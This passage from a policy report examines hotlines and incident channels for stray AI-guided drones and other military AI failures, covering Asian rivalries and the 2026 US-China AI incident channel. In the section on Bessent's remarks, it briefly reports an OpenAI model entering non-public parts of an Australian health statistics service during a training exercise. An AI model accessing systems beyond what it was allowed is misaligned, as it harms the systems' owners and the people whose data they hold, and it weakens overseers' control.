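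| States | Line | Evidence of use | Rules for uncrewed or AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | Hotline between the directors general of military operations | Arranged the ceasefire of May 2025 | None known |
| India and China | Telephones and meetings between local commanders | Border troops reported a lost Indian drone in 2017 | None known |
| Japan and China | Defence hotline, opened in 2023 | Ministers spoke on it in May 2023 | None known |
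| Philippines and China | Channels for maritime incidents, expanded in July 2024 | Little public evidence | None known |
| ASEAN members | Direct link between defence ministers | Little public evidence | None known |
| North and South Korea | Liaison and military lines | North Korea stopped answering in April 2023 | A 2018 agreement restricted drones near the border, but neither side kept to it |
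| North Korea and the US-led UN Command | Telephone at Panmunjom, on the border | North Korea sent a message about border construction in October 2024 | None known |
| Israel and Lebanon | UN peacekeepers pass on messages | In 2025 the Security Council set the mission to end on 31 December 2026 | None known |
| Israel and Syria | Communication cell, agreed in January 2026 | Little public evidence | None known |
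| United States and Iran | Swiss diplomats pass on messages | Carried messages in the crisis of January 2020 | None known |

The Indian drone incident is the closest precedent for what Miotto recommends. In December 2017 the drone lost contact with its ground station on a training flight and crossed into territory held by China, near Sikkim. India's defence ministry said Indian border personnel immediately alerted their Chinese counterparts, who replied with the drone's location. China still protested publicly that India had violated its airspace. The local line worked without any special rule for drones, even though the two armies had ended a tense standoff in the same area only a few months earlier.

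The 2018 agreement between North and South Korea came closest to a written rule. It banned drones within 10 km of the land border in the west and 15 km in the east, so a drone inside the zone was a clear sign that something was wrong. North Korea renounced the agreement in November 2023, and South Korea suspended it fully in June 2024.

In South Asia, India and Pakistan have a working hotline but little other contact. Singh (2026), in *What’s Driving India-Pakistan's Track-II Talks After Operation Sindoor*, reported in June that unofficial talks between them had quietly reopened, while trade was stalled and a major water treaty still suspended. Unofficial experts could draft a list of drone incidents to report, and the two generals' offices could adopt it later without a political summit.

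Several of the channels in the Middle East depend on a third party, which makes them too slow to help once a drone is on its way.

### Proposals for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific

In their 2021 report, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled partly on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies. It would set rules of behaviour for autonomous ships and aircraft in contested areas. States would also share information about where they deploy such systems, and their militaries would consult each other when questions arose, possibly using a hotline during incidents.

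They chose to regulate behaviour because other states can watch a drone's course but can't see its code. They compare this with prize law, the old rules on which vessels warships and privateers could attack and what they could seize. Warships and privateers spent long periods beyond their governments' reach, like an autonomous vessel without a radio link. They argue that the best rules are ones a state would harm itself by breaking.

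One example is a declaration that a state's autonomous systems will not fire first but will fire back. If every state followed this rule, nobody would start shooting unless a system malfunctioned. A vessel whose sensors mistook a flare for a missile launch would fire at a ship that had not fired, and that ship's defences would then fire back under the same rule. The vessel's owner would need a hotline to explain the mistake, and somebody would need the authority to switch off the automatic response.

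CNAS developed these ideas for the Indo-Pacific in a 2024 study of uncrewed ships and aircraft that looked five to fifteen years ahead. It recommended that the United States first make a unilateral declaration, alongside similar declarations by partners such as Australia, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea. The United States would then negotiate a few modest measures with China, and a fuller set later.

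The partners' declarations would build on the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), a voluntary code that Pacific navies adopted in 2014. CUES mentions uncrewed aircraft, but CNAS thinks it needs updating for fully autonomous ones, and that uncrewed surface ships need new or amended agreements. One difficulty is that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as having a crew, so an agreement that borrows this definition may not cover uncrewed vessels.

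The fuller set of measures would include shared radio frequencies for communication between crewed and uncrewed craft. Both sides would also avoid blinding the navigation sensors of uncrewed craft and keep nuclear weapons off those craft. The shared frequencies are the most useful part for accidents, because a captain who saw an uncrewed boat approaching could ask what it was doing without going through a government. If the boat's radio had failed, the captain would still need a line to its owner.

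CNAS would let either side exempt its uncrewed systems from most of these measures at any time. This should make the measures easier to accept, but it also makes them less dependable in a crisis, when, as CNAS acknowledges, one or both sides may set them aside. This is less of a problem for a hotline, because a state can keep using it after suspending its rules of behaviour.

Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a 2023 workshop where experts discussed a draft of the CNAS paper. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, had helped fund the project, so its praise for the workshop isn't independent. The workshop took place shortly after the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years.

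The participants worked through a crisis set in 2030, in which China was holding live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea and the United States sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems in the air and at sea. The organisers split the participants into groups and asked each how the crisis might develop, depending on which confidence-building measures were already in place.

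A workshop that puts several groups through the same crisis is a sensible way to test a hotline, because one group can have the hotline while another goes without. However, Founders Pledge gives no results for the groups and mentions a dedicated hotline only as one possible way of sharing information. The workshop is therefore evidence that specialists took the danger seriously, but not that a hotline would have reduced it.

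### Without a permanent forum or a shared network

Asia and the Middle East have no permanent forum or shared network like the OSCE's that includes all the main rivals.

Two states can at first manage without a shared forum or a dedicated network, because urgent messages pass only between them and an ordinary encrypted link can carry them. Later, they would need somewhere to discuss what had gone wrong and to keep their contact details up to date. A yearly meeting between staff from the two duty desks could do most of this.

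A shared network becomes more useful as more states join. Ten states need 45 separate links to reach each other directly, but only ten if each connects to a central hub. The OSCE's 57 states would need 1,596 direct links, or 57 with a hub. A region could start with direct links between its two or three most dangerous pairs of states and build a hub once enough other states wanted to take part.

Governments have already tried to build a network like the European one in the Middle East. During talks on arms control and regional security in the 1990s, Israel and several Arab governments agreed on a regional communications network, with a temporary hub in The Hague that drew on the European system. The talks stalled in 1995 because Egypt and Israel could not agree on how to deal with Israel's nuclear weapons. Iran and Iraq had never taken part. The technology was fairly easy to adapt, but the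 network depended on the wider talks and stopped developing when they failed.

### Incidents at sea

Miotto's study leaves out warships, which is a serious gap for Asia, where many of the disputes are at sea. The basic procedure should still work there, because a state can name a contact for an uncrewed boat as easily as for a drone and usually has more time to call. The drone in the invented example covers 60 km in 20 minutes. A boat travelling at 20 knots (37 km/h) would take about 97 minutes, so even the example's slower procedure, which takes 14 minutes, would leave about 83 minutes for a response.

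Deciding when to report is harder. A rule that requires a call when a weapon crosses a border won't work where states disagree about the border, as they do in much of the South China Sea. States could instead base the rule on distance from another state's ships and installations. For example, the rule could require an owner to report any uncrewed vessel that is out of its control and within 10 km of a foreign ship.

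A distance of 10 km would be too short for an unprepared owner. At 20 knots, the boat covers it in 16 minutes, so the slower procedure would leave only 2 minutes. If the duty officer has permission in advance, the faster procedure takes 6 minutes and would leave 10. States that can't delegate permission to a duty officer should choose a longer distance, perhaps 20 or 30 km.

Underwater craft are the hardest case. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so an owner may not learn for hours that a craft has gone astray, and the other side may never detect it. Indonesian fishermen have found several underwater gliders, including one in December 2020 that analysts thought was Chinese, though Indonesia's navy did not publicly identify its owner. A hotline can help states after someone finds such a craft, but they are unlikely to receive a warning through it beforehand.

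Civilian rules won't fill the gap soon. According to CNAS, the International Maritime Organization was planning in early 2024 to have mandatory rules for autonomous ships in 2028. It has since postponed them.

### How much trust a line needs

Europe had almost fifty years of practice with confidence-building measures, and much of the system still broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. Rival states elsewhere, with less practice and fewer shared institutions, could reasonably doubt that copying that system would help them.

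Supporters can reply that a narrow hotline requires less trust than inspections and data exchanges, the measures that suffered most. Inspections let foreign officers into military bases, and data exchanges reveal the size and equipment of an army, while a hotline message covers one weapon that has already failed. Argüello, who heads the NPSGLOBAL Foundation, argues in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (2026) that incident channels "do not require full trust" as long as states have contacts, agreed procedures and some expectation of a timely message. Argüello also points out that nuclear rivals often cooperated because their interests converged, even when they did not trust each other.

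Some past cases support this. India and China exchanged information about the lost drone soon after a standoff. The OSCE adopted its second set of cyber measures in 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea. To prevent "misjudgment and accidental conflict", North Korea told American forces in October 2024 about construction work on its border, while ignoring South Korea's calls.

North Korea stopped answering its hotlines with South Korea, even though they too were narrow in purpose and cheap. This is also the best evidence against the reply. Two governments may trust each other very little, but both have to want the line.

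CNAS adds that negotiating a measure can use up trust. It finds that Chinese experts tend to see trust as a precondition for verification, whereas Western governments hope verification will create trust. A hotline partly avoids this dispute because it involves no inspections. Low trust therefore needn't stop two states from setting up a line, although it will make each call less persuasive.

### Bilateral, regional and global routes

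A bilateral line is the quickest to set up, because each government has to reach agreement with only one other. It also suits the typical accident, in which one state's weapon strays towards another's territory. It is less useful when a drone crosses several countries. A small state may also struggle to get a much larger neighbour to agree to a line or to answer calls on it.

A regional arrangement would help with both problems. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, already links its members' defence ministers, and in 2025 they adopted a joint statement on cooperating on AI in defence. But the members' most dangerous disputes are mostly with China, which isn't a member. The ASEAN Regional Forum is a better place for a contact list, because it includes China, India, Pakistan, the United States and both Koreas and already has a list for cyber incidents. The Forum has little permanent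 staff, so a member state would probably have to volunteer to run the tests. The Middle East has no comparable forum that includes both Israel and Iran.

The United Nations has endorsed direct communication between states for years, though not specifically for AI weapons. In 2017 its Disarmament Commission recommended such channels to reduce misunderstandings over conventional weapons, and the UN's repository of military confidence-building measures lists hotlines. Resolution 80/58, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2025, deals with military AI. According to Argüello, it affirms that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system and calls for help for developing countries. These provisions support better preparation for incidents, but they don't set up points of contact or hotlines.

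UNIDIR has come close to recommending hotlines but has not done so. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Framing Paper*, Puscas (2022) warned that a drone straying into a neighbour's airspace at a tense time could have grave consequences. But none of the ten measures in Puscas's 2024 study is a hotline. Delegates from all the UN's regional groups discussed those measures at a workshop in May 2024. The options they raised for cooperation included incident reporting and a way to signal that a system was behaving unexpectedly.

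The delegates also scored the measures from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and for how much good they would do.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks between militaries about scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| New international mechanism for discussing AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| New UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

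The delegates seem to have preferred direct contact between militaries to new institutions, which is encouraging for hotlines. Small delegations worried about too many meetings. These scores are only a rough guide, because a different group of states could have answered differently and nobody asked about hotlines.

Workshop participants also disagreed about whether to start with regional measures. Some pointed out that these had worked well for cyber security, while others feared that small groups would develop separate standards that nobody could later combine. For hotlines, states could address this concern by agreeing on one global message format and letting each pair or region run its own line. A state could then read a report from any other state, even one with which it had no line.

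Global reporting has its own weaknesses. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to submit yearly forms about their laboratories and research. Puscas describes the submissions as scant and inconsistent, partly because some states lack trained staff but more because many are unwilling to submit them. A worldwide contact directory for AI weapons could similarly end up listing people who don't answer.

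The REAIM summits on responsible military AI are less formal. At the February 2026 summit in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, but the United States and China did not. The declaration's main commitments concerned human responsibility, clear chains of command and testing. Some participants wanted an incident database, but states could not use it to warn each other during an accident.

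Bilateral arrangements look best for the most dangerous pairs of rivals, which can start with the lines they already have. India and Pakistan, for example, could add drones to the subjects their generals' offices discuss and agree on a first message. A regional or global directory would be more useful to states that have no line with a neighbour.

### States that import AI weapons

Argüello expects most states to buy or license advanced military AI instead of developing it. When an imported drone strays, the officer who calls the other state may therefore depend on a foreign company for technical information. The operators know where the drone was, but perhaps only the supplier knows how its software responds to jamming or a lost link. A recent remote update may also have made the officer's prepared text inaccurate.

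An importing state also has trouble vouching for everyone who could have controlled the drone. It can say that its own forces did not send the drone across the border, but if the supplier keeps remote access, the state needs the supplier's records to rule out that anyone else did. A suspicious neighbour may ask whether the supplier's government was involved.

Argüello suggests that a state settle five matters before signing a contract:

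- who controls updates and remote access
- which foreign laws or government orders bind the supplier
- whether the state can test and audit the system
- who reports, investigates and suspends the system after an incident
- whether the state can change supplier without losing the capability.

To support a hotline, the contract should require the supplier to describe briefly how each type of drone behaves when it fails, and to have an engineer available at all hours. The supplier should also announce updates before the drones fly with them, so that the duty desk can correct its prepared messages. The contract should list the facts the state may share with a neighbour, because a confidentiality clause could otherwise prevent the duty officer from saying how to stop the drone safely.

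A small state may not have the bargaining power to get all this. Several buyers of the same drone could negotiate together, and Argüello proposes international cooperation to provide model contract clauses and templates for incident reports. If two rivals have bought the same model, each knows roughly how the other's drones behave and can more easily check a report of a failure.

An importer without these contract terms can still send most of the information in an ordinary first message, and should add that it has asked the supplier what the drone will do next.

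## The incident channel between the United States and China

After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced that they would hold a dialogue on AI, open a channel for AI incidents and improve crisis communication between their militaries. The militaries already had several lines to each other, so an officer who has lost control of an AI-guided drone may soon have to choose between the new channel and a military line to warn the other side.

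### What the two governments announced

The short Chinese text, Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), reported that the two sides would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and would set up a communication channel for "AI-related incidents". A separate Xinhua notice, *Urgent: Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026), reported that the militaries would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

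In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), as Lonergan quotes it, the White House promises a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments' statements covered military crisis communication, but that the promise to sign a memorandum came from China's foreign ministry.

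The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese notices use "AI" throughout. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun still referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

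If "super intelligence" is only the Trump administration's new name for AI, the two texts describe the same channel. But researchers normally use the term for AI that far surpasses human abilities, and a drone that compares the ground with a stored map doesn't fit that definition. An American official who took the term literally would conclude that the channel doesn't cover a stray drone, while a Chinese official reading "AI-related incidents" could expect a call about one.

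### What Bessent said the channel is for

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has explained the channel more fully than either text does. Before the summit, he said it was important for the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". He later described a direct way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its SI models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

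The phrase "its SI models" suggests that Bessent was thinking of large AI models more than weapons. EconoTimes mentions a recent accident with such a model. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington would have had good reason to use the new channel.

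The people who negotiated the channel also had little to do with weapons. Bessent proposed it to Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry said the first AI dialogue took place in September under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Neither the Treasury nor the Commerce Ministry commands drones, and neither would normally be the first to learn that one was lost.

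The public texts don't name the office that would run the channel on either side. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles AI in Beijing, while the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for AI and national security in Washington.

The American and Chinese governments also haven't said which incidents count, by either their effects or their causes, or what the recipient of an alert has to do. Under paragraph 17 of the Vienna Document, a state that receives a request for clarification must answer promptly. The two governments have announced no such duty, so a recipient could read an alert and not reply.

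Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that these gaps are dangerous. According to EconoTimes, he pointed to Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as a precedent, and warned that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical event for an attack. The precedent also suggests that a line can open before its rules are complete, since Washington and Moscow had their leaders' hotline from 1963 but did not agree on the ATOM code words until 1976. But thirteen years would be a long time to wait for a list of AI incidents, and a line between duty officers needs such a list more than a line between leaders does.

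### The military lines that already existed

| Line or forum | Since | Purpose | Use when a drone goes astray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline | 1998 | Calls between the presidents | Later, if the incident grows |
| Defense Telephone Link | 2008 | Calls between the defence ministries, with a procedure for crises added in 2015 | First warning, if someone answers |
| Calls between theatre commanders | 2024 | Contact between the regional commands that face each other | First warning, if the commanders can speak at short notice |
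| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | 1998 | Regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air | Reviewing the incident afterwards |
| Rules of behaviour for air and maritime encounters | 2014 | Conduct of ships and aircraft that meet | A standard to compare the drone's behaviour with |
| Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group | 2020 | Talks on how to communicate in a crisis | Writing the procedure beforehand |

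The Defense Telephone Link is the obvious choice for a warning, but it has a poor reputation because China declined calls during the 2023 balloon crisis. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, doubts the line's usefulness for that reason. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

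This objection applies more when the stray drone is Chinese, because a Chinese officer then has to volunteer bad news to a rival without instructions from above. When the drone is American, the Americans have to start the conversation, and the Chinese officer only has to receive a position and pass it on. If Freeman is right, Washington should expect to send more of these warnings than it receives, and should not treat Chinese silence as strong evidence of an attack.

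Rank also complicates contact. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, talked with China's defence minister at a banquet but apparently did not meet him separately. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* suggests this was because the United States has long avoided treating the Chinese minister as the defence secretary's counterpart. In China the Central Military Commission commands the forces, and the defence minister has much less power. A call about a lost drone should not have to wait for protocol officers to match ranks, which is one more reason to have duty officers handle it.

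### What happened in November

The next round of the AI dialogue was due in November. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later and discussed AI. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention a session of the AI dialogue. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the session had taken place or that the incident channel was open. Officials may have met quietly, or may regard the leaders' conversation as the exchange they had promised.

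The memorandum also seems to be unsigned. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no signing, only an agreement to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". According to Profil's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), the South China Morning Post reported in mid-November that the two sides hoped to finish the memorandum before the meeting but were moving slowly because of disagreements inside the American administration. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, so this explanation is uncertain.

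The two militaries' crisis communications working group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that officials discussed "additional channels" and faster ways to communicate. The Chinese defence ministry described the aim as avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

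Naval and air safety experts met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. They reviewed how the two sides had applied the rules of behaviour over the year and discussed topics for 2027, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). None of these accounts mentions AI weapons, although both meetings would have been natural places to discuss them.

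The clearest new development is a reported agreement on human control of military AI. After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes. In the same interview, Bessent gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both statements. Xi's remark in the Chinese account is more general and does not mention military decisions. A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

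Under the narrower version, a single lost reconnaissance drone would hardly matter, because its flight is not a major operation. But if an AI weapon opened fire, its owner would want to say that no human had ordered the shot, which would mean admitting that the weapon had done what the leaders agreed to prevent. That could make an honest owner more reluctant to call. The governments could reduce this reluctance by agreeing not to treat a prompt report of an accident as an admission that the reporting side broke its word.

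Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives them another chance to sign the memorandum or name the offices that will run the AI channel.

### A drone near Taiwan

Suppose an American reconnaissance drone with AI navigation stops responding east of Taiwan and turns towards a group of Chinese warships. Its operators don't know why it turned. The distance, speed and firing range are the same as in the earlier invented example, so the ships will open fire at minute 15 unless a warning reaches them.

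The announcements do not make clear which line should carry the warning. The drone is a military aircraft near foreign warships, so the military line fits. It also steers itself with AI, so the channel the presidents have just created for AI incidents fits too.

An officer at the Pentagon could reasonably think that the AI office should make the call, since the White House set up a channel for such cases and a call on the wrong line might upset a delicate arrangement. An official in the AI office could just as reasonably think that the Pentagon should call, since the drone belongs to the military, nobody has shown the AI to be at fault, and the Pentagon has its own hotline. If either is nervous about announcing a failure to Beijing, they will be inclined to leave the call to the other.

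In the faster version of the earlier example, with advance permission to call, the warning would reach the ships at minute 10, five minutes before they fired. If the two American offices spend more than those five minutes discussing who should call, the warning will come too late.

Game theorists call this situation the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missed warning would do each office 10 units of harm, while calling would do the caller 3 units of harm through blame and embarrassment. If only one office can call, it will, because 3 is less than 10. If two offices can call and neither knows what the other will do, each may stay silent to avoid the 3 units. In the equilibrium where both offices behave alike, each stays silent 30% of the time, because the expected harm from silence is then 30% of 10, which equals the harm from calling. Both stay silent in 9% of incidents,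 whereas a single office would always call.

Real officials can phone each other and ask, so the 9% should not be taken literally. Whatever the true figure is, the remedy is a written rule that makes one office responsible.

The two offices could also make the opposite mistake and both call. One may give the drone's position over the military line while the other offers a guess about its software over the AI channel. If one American tells a Chinese officer that the cause was a navigation error and another says the cause is unknown, the officer may suspect that one of them is lying.

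If the drone were Chinese and heading for Taiwan itself, Taiwan's air defence officers would most need the warning, but Beijing suspended official communication with Taipei in 2016. Beijing could warn Taipei through Washington, but this would take longer and would treat the United States as Taiwan's protector, a role that Beijing rejects. Neither the AI channel nor the memorandum, as announced, would solve this problem. Beijing might more easily accept a narrow arrangement between coastguards or air traffic controllers than one labelled "military".

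For the United States and China, a rule based on what the failed system can do in the next few minutes would work better than one based on whether AI was involved:

| Event | First call | What the other office does |
|---|---|---|
| A drone or uncrewed boat goes out of control near the other side's forces | Military line | The AI office gets a copy and reports the cause later if AI was at fault |
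| A company's AI model breaks into the other country's power grid during a test | AI channel | The military confirms, if asked, that it was not involved |
| Automated military software attacks the other side's network without orders | Military line | The AI office sends technical details as soon as it has them |

The AI channel would therefore be useful for slower work after accidents with weapons. Engineers could use it to explain, weeks later, why the drone turned, and to warn the other side if its systems might have the same fault. The militaries could write the rule into the memorandum, which they have not yet finished.

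### The proposal for a military AI hotline

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai had proposed a different solution shortly before the summit. Both took part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to AsiaOne, the dialogue helps inform official discussions. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

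Jiang called for a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. The main worry was a cyber conflict in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, the other country mistakes the response for an attack, and both retaliate before anyone understands what happened. A government could use the hotline to report that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

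The third option would suit a lost drone, and a military hotline would connect people who can reach the forces involved. But if the governments set up this hotline alongside the Defense Telephone Link and the new AI channel, an officer who had lost a drone would have three lines to choose from. The governments could get most of the benefit by adding Jiang's three categories to the existing military line.

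Sisson proposes a safeguard that would apply before any call, under which only humans could start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure, because a country under attack may be unable to tell a malfunction from an order. Jiang also wants both countries to define "meaningful human control" in the same way, so that they can't use the same words for very different levels of autonomy. A shared definition would also help with Bessent's understanding on human control.

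### American assessments

Lonergan, writing in *War on the Rocks* after the summit, compares the dialogue and the channel with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War and argues that they should not be judged as arms control. The dialogue and the channel don't restrain either country's AI development, change the balance of power or include any means of verification or enforcement.

This is a fair standard, and it makes the missing details more important. A treaty may still limit the number of weapons even if one of its clauses is vague, but a channel can't work until it has staff and a list of incidents.

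Lonergan also notes that both governments worry about AI in nuclear decisions, but that Beijing sees AI as a danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. The two could therefore disagree about what counts as an incident. Chinese officials might want an alert if an American model spreads political material in China, but Washington would probably refuse to treat that as a security incident.

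Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology wrote on the last day of the visit that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line. The White House published its fact sheet later that night. The institute's call for "a habit of talking" still applies, because publishing an intention to talk does not establish the habit. The militaries have begun to form one, with two rounds of talks in November alone, but the AI dialogue has one confirmed session.

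Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, proposes "selective sharing" to get the two countries into the habit of exchanging information. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he suggests that they start with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and share more over time. They would not have to negotiate at the outset what each must disclose. Chan also thinks it matters that the dialogue is official, because Chinese participants need approval from the top before they can engage.

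Discussing public incidents is a low-risk way for the two offices to get to know each other, and the Australian case would be a good first subject. But these discussions would not prepare anyone to report a lost drone at night. "Selective" sharing could also lead a recipient who is used to getting only part of the story to assume that an urgent message is incomplete too. The governments would do better to agree on a fixed first message for emergencies and use Chan's approach for everything else.

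At the same event in October, Chan and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said they hoped the November round would produce two modest results: a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving AI incidents that may cross borders. Chan considered both feasible. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework. Lewis thought the two sides saw the risks too differently and lacked the data for such negotiations, and preferred standards and guidelines.

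A channel also has support in Congress. On 7 October Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, proposed a secure line to Beijing for major AI malfunctions and loss of control over autonomous systems, as part of a wider plan to regulate AI. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) notes that the plan is not legislation. Cantwell's wording would cover an out-of-control drone more clearly than "SI incidents" does.

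### Chinese assessments

Chinese officials and experts have also welcomed more communication, though most of their published comments are general. Song Zhongping, a military commentator, told the state-run Global Times that unintended incidents at sea could have wide consequences and that the two militaries should keep refining their rules. He added in the newspaper's *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) that better hotlines would help keep the region stable. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make improved relations outlast the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

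Chinese diplomats have described the dangers much as American researchers do. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation, and that weapons should stay under human control. China had already warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation".

However, Beijing does not want the bilateral dialogue to become the main forum for AI. When a journalist asked in September whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for global governance, Guo said the United Nations should be the main channel. That position doesn't conflict with an incident line between the two countries, since a UN forum could not warn a ship in time.

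Guo also called the dialogue "integral" to a constructive relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Tying an emergency line to the wider relationship is a weakness. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled talks between theatre commanders and meetings under the maritime agreement. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with the United States over weapons sales to Taiwan. China could suspend the AI channel too, and would be most likely to do so during a dispute over Taiwan, when a stray drone there would be hardest to explain. The two governments could guard against this by agreeing in the memorandum that either side may cancel meetings in protest but both will keep answering urgent messages.
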